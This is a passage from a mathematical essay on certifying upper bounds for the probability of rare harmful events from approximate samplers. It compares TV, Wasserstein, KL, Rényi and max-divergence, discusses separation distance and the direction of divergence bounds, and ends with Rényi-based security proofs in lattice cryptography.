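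With W₁, the bound includes an additive term equal to the error divided by the margin. If the error is one millimetre and the margin is half a metre, this term is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, even if q never produces a near miss. Reducing it to 10⁻⁶ would take a margin of a kilometre. Changing the margin cannot remove the problem, because the W₁ error itself allows the true distribution to put more probability on E than q does. If every outcome q produces is within a distance D of a collision, moving a fraction W₁/D of them into E changes the distribution by at most W₁ in Wasserstein distance. With D = 100 metres, the true probability of a collision could therefore be 10⁻⁵ or more. W₂ is much better, since the corresponding fraction is (W₂/D)², or 10⁻¹⁰ for the same one-millimetre error.

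Some harms also have no natural margin, because a valve is either open or closed and a program either deletes a file or does not. We can set the distance between any two different outcomes to 1, but then W₁ equals the TV distance, and W_∞ is below 1 only if q and π are identical.

Even where a margin exists, using it requires a proof of the W_∞ bound. Mangoubi and Vishnoi describe one way to get such a bound, which is to show that two coupled copies of a Markov chain get closer with probability 1, not just on average. This is hard to achieve when the target has several separate clusters. Suppose two clusters are 10 units apart, and q gives one of them a weight of 0.501 instead of 0.5. The extra 0.001 of probability has to cross the gap, so W_∞ is at least 10, although this adds only about 0.01 to W₁.

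One can also derive a W_∞ bound from a TV bound. *Tractable MCMC for Private Learning with Pure and Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2023) gives a lemma for this conversion and a sampler that converges in W_∞. *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to bounded convex sets in d dimensions. To guarantee that W_∞ is at most Δ, the conversion needs a TV error of order Δ^d, which the paper shows is nearly the best possible. For Δ = 0.1 in ten dimensions, that is about 10⁻¹⁰, ignoring constants.

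The requirement is so strict because a small change in TV can move some probability a long way. If we delete a ball of radius Δ from a distribution and spread its probability over the rest, the TV changes only by the ball's probability, but the probability at the centre has to move at least Δ. A TV bound can therefore guarantee a W_∞ below Δ only if the TV error is smaller than the probability of every such ball, including any inside E. If E contains such a ball and the system is safe, the TV error is then already below τ, and the plain additive bound q(E) + ε may well be enough without any margin.

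## From KL to max-divergence: how much each bound says about a rare event

Bounds on TV and W₁ fail for rare events because they put no limit on the density ratio dπ/dq. Divergences do limit it, either on average or at every outcome. Write r(x) for the density ratio at the outcome x, and E_π and E_q for averages over draws from π and q. The divergences that matter here are:

- the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖q) = E_π[ln r]
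- the chi-squared divergence, χ²(π, q) = E_q[(r − 1)²]
- the Rényi divergence of order α, D_α(π‖q) = ln(E_q[r^α]) / (α − 1), for α > 1
- the max-divergence, D_∞(π‖q) = ln(largest value of r)

All of these divergences are zero when π = q and infinite when some event has positive probability under π but zero under q. A finite bound on any of them therefore excludes the sampler that redraws whenever it produces a harmful outcome. The order of the arguments matters because a bound on D(q‖π) would not give the results below.

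*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that D_α never decreases as α grows, is at least KL for α ≥ 1, and equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. So KL ≤ D₂ ≤ D₁₀ ≤ D_∞ for any pair of distributions. Researchers who study samplers use the same ordering. *Rényi-infinity constrained sampling with d^3 membership queries* (Kook and Zhang, 2024) places TV² just below KL, though it measures the divergence of the output from the target.

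These divergences can differ greatly. Suppose π gives an event probability 10⁻³, q gives it 10⁻³ × e⁻¹⁰⁰, and the two distributions agree conditional on whether the event occurs. KL is only about 0.099, because it averages the logarithm of π/q under π, and the event's log-ratio of 100 has a weight of 10⁻³ and so adds 0.1. D₂ is the logarithm of the average ratio. That average is about 10⁻³ × e¹⁰⁰, so D₂ is about 93. D_∞ is the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is 100.

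### The largest π(E) for a reported q(E)

Suppose we record only whether E happened. By the data-processing inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës prove for every order, this cannot increase the divergence between the distributions. So if the full distributions have a divergence of at most D, so do the two-outcome distributions that give E probabilities π(E) and q(E). This limit gives the exact worst case for π(E), because rescaling q by one constant factor inside E and another outside can produce a π for which the record has the same divergence as the full outcomes.

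The inequality also helps when the sampler draws theories from an approximate posterior and the world model then generates outcomes from each theory without further error. The divergence between the outcome distributions is at most the divergence between the posteriors, so a guarantee for the posterior sampler also applies to the harm event.

For KL, the two-outcome inequality is

π(E) ln(π(E)/q(E)) + (1 − π(E)) ln((1 − π(E))/(1 − q(E))) ≤ D.

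It has no closed-form solution, but it is easy to solve numerically. With q(E) = 10⁻⁹ and D = 0.1, π(E) can be as large as 6.8 × 10⁻³. The bound falls very slowly as q(E) shrinks, roughly in proportion to 1/ln(1/q(E)). If q(E) is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, π(E) can still be as large as 4.5 × 10⁻⁴. Many papers go from KL to TV through Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), which gives an even weaker bound. Here it bounds TV by 0.22, so the harm probability could be as high as 0.22.

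For χ², start from π(E) − q(E), which is the average under q of (r − 1) times the indicator of E. Since r − 1 averages zero under q, subtracting the constant q(E) from the indicator changes nothing. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

π(E) ≤ q(E) + √(χ² · q(E)(1 − q(E))).

For a general order α, π(E) is the average under q of r times the indicator. Hölder's inequality bounds this by (E_q[r^α])^(1/α) · q(E)^((α−1)/α), and by the definition of D_α that is

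π(E) ≤ (q(E) · e^(D_α))^((α−1)/α).

For max-divergence, r is at most e^(D_∞) everywhere, so π(E) ≤ e^(D_∞) · q(E).

The table compares the bounds for a divergence of 0.1 and q(E) = 10⁻⁹. The second column uses Pinsker's inequality for KL and Hölder's for the finite orders, and the third solves the two-outcome inequality exactly. The exact solution for D₂ is the χ² bound, with χ² = e^0.1 − 1 = 0.105. The last column gives the largest q(E) for which one could certify a threshold of 10⁻⁶.

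| Bound of 0.1 on | Simple bound on π(E) | Exact worst case | q(E) needed for τ = 10⁻⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL | 0.22 | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴³⁴³⁶ |
| D₂ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| D₁₀ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| D₃₀ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| D_∞ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

The last column matters because someone has to show that q(E) is that small. If n draws from q contain no harm, q(E) is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Under the max-divergence bound, 3.3 million harm-free draws are enough for the threshold of 10⁻⁶. The D₂ bound requires about 3 × 10¹¹, and under the KL bound no number of draws would be enough.

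KL can also be small despite large errors in the tails, even for ordinary distributions. Van Erven and Harremoës mention a target π with density e^(−2|x|) and a standard normal q. KL is 0.17, but the Rényi divergence of every order above 1 is infinite, because the target's tails fall much more slowly than the normal's. The event x ≥ 6 is about 3,100 times more likely under π than under q, and x ≥ 10 is about 10¹⁴ times more likely.

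A small KL is not evidence of a large error. Suppose half of q's draws land in a region that π rules out, and q is otherwise exact. The density ratio π/q is then either 2 or 0, and every order from KL to D_∞ equals ln 2 = 0.69. If q(E) = 10⁻⁹, knowing that D_∞ is 0.69 guarantees π(E) ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁹, while knowing only that KL is 0.69 guarantees no better than π(E) ≤ 0.042 for the same sampler.

### What a finite order loses

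Hölder's bound raises q(E) to the power (α − 1)/α, so even if D_α is tiny, the bound on π(E)/q(E) is about q(E)^(−1/α), which grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. For q(E) = 10⁻⁹, this factor is about 32,000 at order 2, 7.9 at order 10 and 2.0 at order 30. For q(E) = 10⁻¹², it is 2.5 at order 30 and falls to 2.0 only at order 40.

The exact two-outcome bound also tightens as D_α shrinks, which gives another way to stay within a factor of two. At q(E) = 10⁻⁹, this requires D₂ to be at most 10⁻⁹, D₁₀ at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, or D₃₀ at most 0.025. For D_∞, 0.69 is enough at any q(E). At low orders, the divergence has to be about as small as the probability in question, the same difficulty as with TV.

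Some distributions do lose this power of q(E), so a better proof could not remove the loss. Birghila and colleagues take a reference distribution whose tail probability falls like x^(−β) and look for the heaviest tail within a given χ² divergence of it. That tail falls like x^(−β/2), which matches the square root in the order-2 bound.

*Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) fits a gamma distribution to the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries. The fitted shape parameter is 5.38, so the fitted probability that a battery fails within t charging cycles is proportional to t^5.38 for small t. The data only weakly constrain this exponent, because the sample is small and hardly any of the batteries failed early.

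Suppose the true shape parameter is 5. The probability of early failure is then proportional to t⁵, and the density ratio grows without limit as t goes to zero, so D_∞ is infinite. D_α is finite for orders below 5.38/0.38, about 14. The true probability of an early failure is proportional to q(E)^(5/5.38), or q(E)^0.93. The highest finite order gives the same power, because (α − 1)/α is also 0.93 at order 14.

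### Choosing the order to fit the event

With the divergence fixed at 0.1, as in the table, max-divergence clearly gives the tightest bound. For a particular π and q, however, D_α rises with α. Raising the order brings the exponent on q(E) closer to 1 but also increases the divergence, so the tightest bound often comes from an order between KL and max-divergence.

Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, developed bounds of this kind for engineers who have a tractable model and want to know how far the true probability of a rare event could be from the model's. They point out that relative error is usually what matters for such events, and that the standard KL-based bounds are of no use. Their upper bound on an event's probability is the same as Hölder's bound above, but the formula looks different because they define the divergence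 as D_α/α.

In one example, Atar and colleagues consider a Brownian path, the continuous version of a random walk, which starts at 0 and runs for one unit of time. The event is that the path exceeds 4 at some point. In the tractable model the path has no drift, and the probability is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The true process has a drift that is not known exactly and may depend on the path's current position, but its size never exceeds 0.1. They calculate that D_α is then at most 0.005α.

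Putting this into Hölder's bound and minimising over α gives an upper bound of 9.8 × 10⁻⁵, at α of about 44. If the drift is a constant 0.1 upwards, the exact probability is 9.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the bound is only 4% too high. The KL bound of 0.005 alone would allow a probability as high as 2.0 × 10⁻³. Max-divergence gives no useful bound, because the density ratio grows without limit as the path's endpoint rises.

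Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, turn this minimisation into a general theorem. It bounds ln π(E) − ln q(E) from above and below, using the order that gives the tightest bound on each side. The lower bound uses the divergence with its arguments swapped. The upper bound becomes trivial (π(E) ≤ 1) once KL(π‖q) reaches ln(1/q(E)), or 20.7 for q(E) = 10⁻⁹. They treat the max-divergence bound as the limit of infinite order and call it "much cruder". This is consistent with the table, because for a given pair of distributions the minimum over all orders can't be worse than the limit.

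Dupuis and colleagues also study how sensitive the probability of a rare event is to a model parameter, measured by how fast ln P(A) changes as the parameter changes. The classical Cramér–Rao-type bound on this sensitivity uses only a variance and grows like 1/√P(A). For the event x ≥ 6 under a standard normal, with the mean as the parameter, the classical bound is about 31,800, while the true sensitivity is 6.16. The bound by Dupuis and colleagues uses all the exponential moments and here equals √(2 ln(1/P(A))) = 6.44. The same value bounds the sensitivity of every event at least as likely as x ≥ 6.

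Birrell and colleagues compare KL and Rényi bounds on the same sets of distributions and find that the KL bound is tighter for typical events, while the Rényi bound is tighter for sufficiently rare ones. Computing both takes little more work than computing one, so they recommend using the smaller.

### A ratio with a small exception

One can also bound the ratio almost everywhere and allow a small amount of probability to break the rule. This leads to the mixed form

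π(E) ≤ e^ε · q(E) + δ for every event E.

This is the max-divergence bound when δ = 0, and the TV bound with additive error δ when ε = 0. Most useful guarantees lie between these two extremes.

For a given ε, the smallest δ that works is the largest value of π(A) − e^ε · q(A) over all events A. The maximum occurs at the set B of outcomes where r exceeds e^ε, meaning that q is too low by more than the permitted factor. The maximum is at most π(B), so δ = π(B) always works.

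The thresholds that the mixed form can certify depend far more on δ than on ε, because it cannot certify any threshold below δ. Even if q(E) = 0, it allows π(E) = δ, and a π that gives E the full e^ε · q(E) + δ can satisfy the guarantee for all other events too. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻³, no threshold below 10⁻³ can be certified, and a TV error of 10⁻³ has the same limitation. With δ = 10⁻⁹, a threshold of 10⁻⁶ can be certified whenever q(E) is at most 9.0 × 10⁻⁷, which is almost the same limit as under pure max-divergence.

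A Rényi bound implies a mixed bound. The average of r^(α−1) under π is e^((α−1)D_α), so by Markov's inequality the probability under π that r exceeds e^ε is at most

δ = e^(−(α−1)(ε − D_α)).

For order 30, D₃₀ = 0.1 and a permitted factor of 2, this gives π(E) ≤ 2q(E) + 3.4 × 10⁻⁸. For order 2 and the same divergence, reducing δ to 10⁻⁷ requires ε = 16.2, which permits a factor of about 11 million. Kook and Zhang note the same correspondence in data privacy, where guarantees include a δ unless the order is infinite.

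### Relative errors over many steps

Suppose q generates an episode one step at a time, and the density ratio for the next state is at most e^ε at every step, whatever has happened so far. The density ratio for the whole episode is the product of the ratios at the steps, so over n steps it is at most e^(nε). With ε = 10⁻⁴ and 10,000 steps, the bound is e, or about 2.7. If q gives harm during the episode a probability of 10⁻⁹, the true probability is at most about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, whereas a TV error of 10⁻⁴ per step allowed harm in up to 63% of episodes.

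Errors still compound if each step is too inaccurate. With ε = 10⁻³, the factor over 10,000 steps is about 22,000. To stay within a factor of two, ε has to be below 7 × 10⁻⁵. TV had to be about 10⁻¹⁰ per step for a total error of 10⁻⁶, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the relative error has to hold for every possible next state, including very unlikely ones. That may be much harder to achieve than a small TV.

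The other divergences add up in the same way. Van Erven and Harremoës show that D_α over independent steps is the sum of the divergences at the steps, for every order. If the steps depend on the past, the sum is still an upper bound as long as the bound for each step holds after every possible history. A divergence of 10⁻⁴ per step becomes 1 over 10,000 steps, and the largest π(E) for q(E) = 10⁻⁹ is then

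- 0.059 if the bound is on KL,
- 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ for D₂,
- 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ for D₁₀,
- 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ for D_∞.

Sometimes the event becomes rarer as the system grows. Atar and colleagues consider the probability that a queue exceeds a limit proportional to n at some point during n time slots, when customers arrive at random and the server can handle a fixed number per slot. Under the tractable model, this probability falls roughly like e^(−cn) for some constant c. If the true arrivals have a divergence D_α of at most d per slot, the total divergence over n slots is at most dn, and Hölder's bound on the true probability falls like e^(−(c−d)n(α−1)/α). The bound therefore tightens as n grows, provided d is smaller than c. A bound with an additive error does not improve in this way, because the error stays the same or grows while the event's probability shrinks.

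In the mixed form, ε and δ both add across steps, so an (ε, δ) guarantee at each of n steps gives an (nε, nδ) guarantee for the episode. A δ of 10⁻¹² per step adds up to 10⁻⁸ over 10,000 steps.

Samplers also build up errors when they reach the target through a series of intermediate distributions. Max-divergence bounds can be combined across these stages by multiplying the factors. If π is within a factor K₁ of some intermediate distribution, and that distribution is within a factor K₂ of q, then π is within a factor K₁K₂ of q. Kook and Zhang discuss samplers that start from a simple distribution and need each stage to start close to its own target in density ratio. Older methods can prove only that the output of a stage is close in TV. This loses the ratio bound, so the final guarantee is also only in TV, however good the other stages are.

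### Is max-divergence stricter than necessary?

A max-divergence bound covers every event, but a verifier may care about only one. Demanding an accurate ratio for outcomes that harm nobody seems wasteful. Birrell and colleagues also call a uniform bound on the density ratio "untenable" in many cases. For battery lifetimes, such a bound would rule out any true distribution in which the probability of failure within t cycles shrinks more slowly than t^5.38 as t goes to zero.

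If E is known in advance, the objection is correct, and r only needs to be at most K on E. An even weaker condition would bound only the average of r over E under q, but that average is π(E)/q(E), which is what we are trying to bound. Birrell and colleagues also define "goal-oriented" Rényi divergences, which depend on the quantity of interest. Evaluating them still requires D_α(π‖q), so they give a better result from a bound on that divergence but do not remove the need for that bound.

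In practice, E is often not fixed in advance. An agent that searches for actions with a low q(E) is choosing the event, and someone who proves a theorem about a sampler usually doesn't know which specification it will serve. If the factor K has to hold for every event, a bound on anything weaker than max-divergence is not enough, because D_∞ is the logarithm of the largest π(A)/q(A) over all events A.

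Max-divergence is too strict in requiring one factor to hold at every level of rarity. Take the earlier example of a normal target π with standard deviation 1.001 and a standard normal q. The density ratio grows without limit far from the mean, so D_∞ is infinite, but D_α is finite up to order 500. At order 490 it is about 0.003, and for the event x ≥ 6, Hölder's bound on π(E) is 4.6% above q(E), while the true excess is about 4%. The mixed form does just as well. With ε = 0.1, the probability under π of landing where the ratio exceeds e^0.1 is below 10⁻²³, so π(E) ≤ 1.11 · q(E) + 10⁻²³ for every event, and the added 10⁻²³ is far below any threshold anyone has proposed.

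A verifier can therefore relax max-divergence considerably without knowing E. With a threshold τ of 10⁻⁶ and a divergence of 0.1, q(E) must be at most 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ at infinite order and 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ at order 30. At order 2, the requirement is about 95,000 times stricter than at infinite order. The objection is much weaker if "max-divergence" is taken to mean a divergence of order well above ln(1/τ), which is about 14 here.

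## Which way round the divergence must be bounded

The bounds on π(E) in terms of KL, Rényi and max-divergence all need D(π‖q), the average or largest value of a density ratio with the target on top. Theorems about samplers usually bound D(q‖π), which has the output on top. For max-divergence, D_∞(q‖π) ≤ ε means that q(A) ≤ e^ε · π(A) for every event A. Setting A = E and rearranging gives

π(E) ≥ e^(−ε) · q(E).

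This is a lower bound on the probability of harm, so it can show that a system is dangerous. If q(E) = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 0.1, then π(E) is at least 9.0 × 10⁻⁶, well above a threshold of 10⁻⁶. If we knew only that the TV error was at most 10⁻³, we couldn't tell whether π(E) exceeded the threshold.

A certificate of safety needs an upper bound, and the only other thing we can do with the inequality is apply it to the complement of E. That gives 1 − q(E) ≤ e^ε(1 − π(E)), or

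π(E) ≤ q(E) + (1 − e^(−ε))(1 − q(E)) ≤ q(E) + ε.

The error is additive again. The complement has a probability close to 1, so a small relative error in it can be far larger than π(E). With ε = 0.1 and q(E) = 10⁻⁹, π(E) can be as high as 0.095. In the other direction, a bound of 0.1 on KL(π‖q), the weakest of these divergences, limits π(E) to 6.8 × 10⁻³ for the same q(E). So a bound on the strongest divergence in the wrong direction guarantees less about a rare harm than a bound on KL(π‖q).

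### Cutting the harm out of the target

The earlier sampler that redraws every harmful outcome shows that this additive bound is the best possible. Its output q is π conditioned on E not happening, with π(E) = 10⁻³ as before. Van Erven and Harremoës show that conditioning a distribution on an event A produces a divergence of −ln(probability of A) from the original, whatever the order. Here A is the complement of E, so

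KL(q‖π) = D₂(q‖π) = D_∞(q‖π) = −ln 0.999 ≈ 0.0010005.

This value would suggest an excellent sampler, even though the sampler never produces the harm. With ε = 0.0010005 and q(E) = 0, the upper bound above gives exactly π(E) ≤ 0.001. If the arguments are swapped, the KL divergence and every divergence of higher order are infinite.

When q(E) = 0, a bound of D on the divergence of q from π allows π(E) to be as large as 1 − e^(−D). This limit is the same for KL, max-divergence and every order in between, so raising the order doesn't help.

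The example doesn't depend on q(E) being exactly zero either. If q(E) is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ instead, D_∞(q‖π) hardly changes, while D_∞(π‖q) is about 223.

Standard variational inference chooses q to minimise KL(q‖π). Leaving out a harm of probability 10⁻³ adds only about 0.001 to that objective, so the best fit from a simple family of distributions may well omit it.

### Why sampling theorems put the output first

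Sampler designers are concerned with a different rare event. Many samplers propose a point and reject it if it fails a test, so a run is slow if it visits places where nearly every proposal fails. These places have little probability under π, and the designer wants them to have little probability under the sampler's actual distribution q too, which requires a bound on q/π.

This is also the idea behind a warm start, an initial distribution whose density is everywhere at most M times that of the target π. As Kook and Zhang explain, the expected number of rejections from such a start is at most M times the expected number from π. More generally, the average of any non-negative function under the starting distribution is at most M times its average under π.

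The designer knows that an event is rare under π and wants it to be rare under q. The verifier has the reverse problem, having seen that harm is rare under q and wanting to know whether it is rare under π. A warm start does not guarantee this, because it can give E probability zero. If E has probability 10⁻³ under π, the cut-out distribution is a warm start with M = 1.001.

### A sampler that converges but understates the tail

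The cut-out sampler is artificial, but the same gap appears in one of the simplest convergent processes. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process pulls a point towards zero in proportion to its distance and adds random noise. With the noise scaled appropriately, its long-run distribution is the standard normal, N(0,1). If it starts from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v₀, it is still normal at time t, with mean 0 and variance

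v = 1 − (1 − v₀)e^(−2t).

Suppose it starts too narrow, so that v₀ is below 1. The ratio q/π is largest at x = 0, where it equals 1/√v, so D_∞(q‖π) = −½ ln v. This is 0.053 when v reaches 0.9, and it keeps falling to zero. The opposite ratio is

π(x)/q(x) = √v · exp(x²(1/v − 1)/2),

which grows without limit as x moves away from zero. D_∞(π‖q) is therefore infinite at every finite time, however long the process runs. How much this matters depends on how far out the event is:

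| Variance of q | D_∞(q‖π) | Finite orders of D_α(π‖q) | π/q for the event x > 6 | π/q for the event x > 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | below 2 | 92 million | 7 × 10²¹ |
| 0.9 | 0.053 | below 10 | 7.8 | 270 |
| 0.99 | 0.0050 | below 100 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.00050 | below 1,000 | 1.02 | 1.05 |

At a variance of 0.9, the output's probability of x > 6 is about eight times too small, and its probability of x > 10 is about 270 times too small. At a variance of 0.999, both errors are small even though D_∞(π‖q) is infinite, so an infinite value does not always indicate a large error at the events of interest, as the normal target with standard deviation 1.001 already showed. But D_∞(q‖π) is only 0.053 at a variance of 0.9, despite the large error at x > 10, and a verifier can't tell from that value where the errors are.

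The finite orders in the right direction do. The formula for normal distributions in van Erven and Harremoës gives

D_α(π‖q) = [α ln v − ln(1 − α(1 − v))] / (2(α − 1)),

which is finite only while α(1 − v) is below 1, or α < 1/(1 − v). At v = 0.9 the divergence is 0.006 at order 2, 0.021 at order 5 and 0.085 at order 9, and at order 10 it is infinite. Higher orders become finite as the process runs. An order above 14, the level suggested earlier for a threshold of 10⁻⁶, first becomes available when v passes 0.93.

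Even at v = 0.9, these orders give a good certificate. The output q gives the event E, x > 6, a probability of 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰. Hölder's bound with the best order, about 9.8, gives π(E) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, and the true value is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. For the same q, knowing only that D_∞(q‖π) = 0.053 gives π(E) ≤ 0.051.

### Starting too wide

If the process starts too wide, the ratio π/q is largest at x = 0. When the variance has fallen to 1.1, that maximum is √1.1 ≈ 1.05, so π(E) ≤ 1.05 · q(E) for every event E. The output makes x > 6 about five times too likely, which errs on the safe side. By the usual standard this is the worse sampler, because D_∞(q‖π) is infinite and D_α(q‖π) is finite only for orders below 11.

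One general reason to prefer a wide start is that D_α(π‖q) can never increase as the chain runs. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because a Markov chain with π as its long-run distribution leaves π unchanged at each step. If the starting distribution satisfies π(A) ≤ K · q(A) for every event A, so does the output at every later time. Such a start is hard to find because it must cover every region where π might have weight, and in many dimensions K may be extremely large.

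One can also repair a sampler that is too narrow, such as the one with variance 0.9, by replacing one draw in a hundred with a draw from N(0, 1.1). The ratio π/q for this mixture is at most 6.4 everywhere, because the wider component keeps q from becoming too small in the tails. For x > 6 this gives the bound π(E) ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, about 15% above the true value. The repair works because we know that the target's tails are no heavier than those of N(0, 1.1). Without such knowledge, as with a harm hidden in an unexplored part of a posterior, there is no obvious distribution to mix in.

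### Infinity-distance and separation distance

Two measures in the literature do bound the ratio in the direction a verifier needs. One is the infinity-distance, which Mangoubi and Vishnoi define as the largest absolute value of ln(q/π). It is the larger of D_∞(q‖π) and D_∞(π‖q), and a bound of ε on it gives

e^(−ε) · q(E) ≤ π(E) ≤ e^ε · q(E).

Only the right-hand inequality matters for certifying safety. The left-hand one lets a verifier reject dangerous systems as well.

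The other measure bounds only the side that safety needs. The separation distance s is the largest relative shortfall of the output,

s = largest value of 1 − q(x)/π(x).

If s is below 1, then q(x) ≥ (1 − s)π(x) at every outcome, and adding this up over E gives

π(E) ≤ q(E)/(1 − s).

A separation of 0.1 allows π(E) to exceed q(E) by up to 11%, and a separation of 0.5 allows up to a factor of two. Since D_∞(π‖q) = −ln(1 − s), separation is the max-divergence in the right direction, re-expressed on a scale from 0 to 1. The TV distance is never more than s, but a small TV distance doesn't imply a small separation. For example, the cut-out sampler has a separation of 1.

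*Commutation relations and Markov chains* (2007) credits the idea to Aldous and Diaconis, who used it to study how fast Markov chains converge. It isn't a true metric, because swapping q and π changes its value. *Up-down chains and scaling limits* (2025) notes that it satisfies all the other axioms. Papers in this branch of the literature already use the useful convention, with the chain's current distribution in the numerator and the long-run distribution in the denominator.

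Proofs often bound separation with a strong stationary time, a random time T such that, given that T has occurred by step t, the chain's state at step t has exactly the distribution π. The probability of being at x at step t is then at least π(x) times the probability that T has occurred, so s is at most the probability that T hasn't occurred. *Topics in Markov chains* (2015) recounts a theorem by Aldous and Diaconis that some strong stationary time makes this bound exact, at least for well-behaved chains on a finite set of states, and applies the method to random walks on a hypercube.

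A simple version of that walk has a state of 100 bits. At each step we pick one bit at random and replace it with a fair coin toss. Once we have picked every bit at least once, all 2¹⁰⁰ states are equally likely. The probability that some bit is still unpicked after t steps is at most 100 × 0.99^t, which falls below one half after 528 steps. From then on π(E) ≤ 2q(E) for every event E, including single states, each of which has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹ under π.

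Fewer steps are enough if the harm event depends on only part of the state. White (2019), in *Strong stationary times for features of random walks*, studies how long a chain must run before a feature of its state, rather than the whole state, is close to its long-run distribution. If harm means that 30 particular bits are all 1, which has probability 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ under π, we only need to have picked those 30 bits, so the same factor of two holds after 408 steps.

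TV accuracy can also imply a bound on separation, if it holds from every starting state. This works for reversible chains, in which the long-run flow of probability from x to y equals the flow from y to x. Suppose that after t steps the chain is within TV d of π wherever it started. The distributions from any two starting states are then within 2d of each other. After 2t steps, q(y)/π(y) for a chain started at x is a sum over the possible midpoints z,

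q(y)/π(y) = Σ p(x,z) · p(y,z)/π(z),

where p(x,z) is the probability of getting from x to z in t steps. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this sum is at least (1 − 2d)², as long as d is below one half. With d = 0.1, π(E) is at most about 1.6 · q(E), however rare E is.

The additive error gives a relative bound here because the condition covers every starting state, including those inside E. A chain that starts in E must also spread out to π within t steps, and reversibility then forces chains from elsewhere to enter E about as often as they should. TV accuracy from one convenient start is a weaker condition that allows the cut-out sampler. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process doesn't satisfy the stronger condition at any finite time, because a starting point can be arbitrarily far from zero.

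### Reading the direction of a published theorem

The abstract of Kook and Zhang describes a sampler for the uniform distribution on a convex body. The sampler converges in Rényi-infinity divergence, their name for max-divergence, which they call "the strongest of commonly considered performance metrics". Their main theorem bounds D_∞(q‖π) by ε. By itself, this bound gives a verifier only π(E) ≤ q(E) + ε.

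A lemma on the way to that result is stronger. For a body of limited diameter and a sufficiently warm start, it shows that

1 − ε ≤ q(x)/π(x) ≤ 1 + ε

at every point of the body. The separation is then at most ε, and π(E) ≤ q(E)/(1 − ε). The main theorem loses the lower half because the full algorithm first cuts the body down. It discards everything beyond a certain distance from the origin, up to a fraction ε/3 of the volume, and samples from what remains. The output never lands in the discarded part.

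Kook and Zhang point this out in a remark, where they call the missing two-sided property "slightly stronger". That description seems fair for estimating a volume or an average. For a verifier, however, the algorithm is a published instance of the cut-out example. With ε = 0.003, the discarded part may hold up to a thousandth of the target's probability. It consists of the points furthest from the origin, which is where the harm would be if harm means an extreme value.

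The lemmas for their intermediate stages bound |q/π − 1| by 1. Although this bound is two-sided in form, it guarantees only that q is at most twice π, because a ratio of 0 also satisfies it. A bound on |q/π − 1| gives q/π a positive lower bound only if it is below 1.

One can still recover a useful guarantee from the proof. On the part that the algorithm keeps, the final stage is accurate to within a factor of 1 ± ε/3, so

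π(E) ≤ q(E)/(1 − ε/3) + ε/3.

This is the mixed form again, with the discarded volume as its additive term. With ε = 3 × 10⁻⁷, it certifies a threshold of 10⁻⁶ whenever q(E) is at most about 9 × 10⁻⁷. Showing that E lies entirely within the kept part would remove the additive term.

*A Unified Complexity Bound for Logconcave Sampling* (Kook and Vempala, 2026) also bounds D_∞(q‖π), for all log-concave targets, which are those whose log-density is a concave function, as it is for a normal distribution. Its proof also restricts the sampler to a bounded region, which contains at least 1 − ε/2 of the target's probability. If the target is a normal distribution, the output therefore never reaches the far tail, and D_∞(π‖q) is infinite however small ε is.

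Guarantees of finite order usually have the same direction. *Oracle-based Uniform Sampling from Convex Bodies* (2025) states its Rényi bound with the output first, and *Reflected Proximal Dynamics for Accelerated High-Accuracy Log-Concave Sampling and Beyond* (2026) defines both its divergences and its warm start that way. A phrase such as "ε-close in Rényi divergence" doesn't show which argument comes first, so one has to check which density is in the numerator of the definition. If it is the output's, the proof may still contain a lower bound on q/π. To find what destroyed that bound, one can look at any step that truncates the target.

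## Cryptography, privacy and AI policies: closeness notions chosen for rare events

Cryptographers need a bound on D(q‖π), which is of little use to a verifier. They assume that an attack almost never succeeds when a program draws its random numbers from an exact distribution π. The real program draws from an approximation q, and they have to show that the attack still almost never succeeds. If E is the event that the attack succeeds, they know π(E) is small and need to bound q(E). The useful density ratio is therefore q/π, following the general rule that the distribution with the unknown probability goes in the numerator.

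### Forging a signature

Lattice-based cryptography builds encryption and digital signatures from problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. These problems seem hard even for quantum computers. Lattice-based signature schemes often sample from a discrete Gaussian, a bell curve restricted to the integers. The rare event E is that an attacker forges a signature. At a security level of 128 bits, an attacker's running time divided by its chance of success must be at least 2¹²⁸, so a short attack can succeed with probability at most about 2⁻¹²⁸, or 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

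The traditional proof uses TV, so its additive error has to be about 2⁻¹²⁸ as well. Bai, Langlois and colleagues (2015), in *Improved security proofs in lattice-based cryptography*, replace TV with a Rényi divergence. Their "probability preservation" inequality is Hölder's bound rearranged:

π(E) ≥ q(E)^(α/(α−1)) · e^(−D_α(q‖π)).

An attacker who succeeds against the real program with probability q(E) therefore succeeds against the ideal one with at least the probability on the right. If the ideal scheme is secure, no such attacker exists. At infinite order the exponent is 1, so D_∞(q‖π) = ln 2 reduces security by at most one bit, even though the TV between the two distributions may be as large as one half. At order 2 the exponent is 2, so an ideal success probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ guarantees only that the real one is at most about 2⁻⁶⁴.

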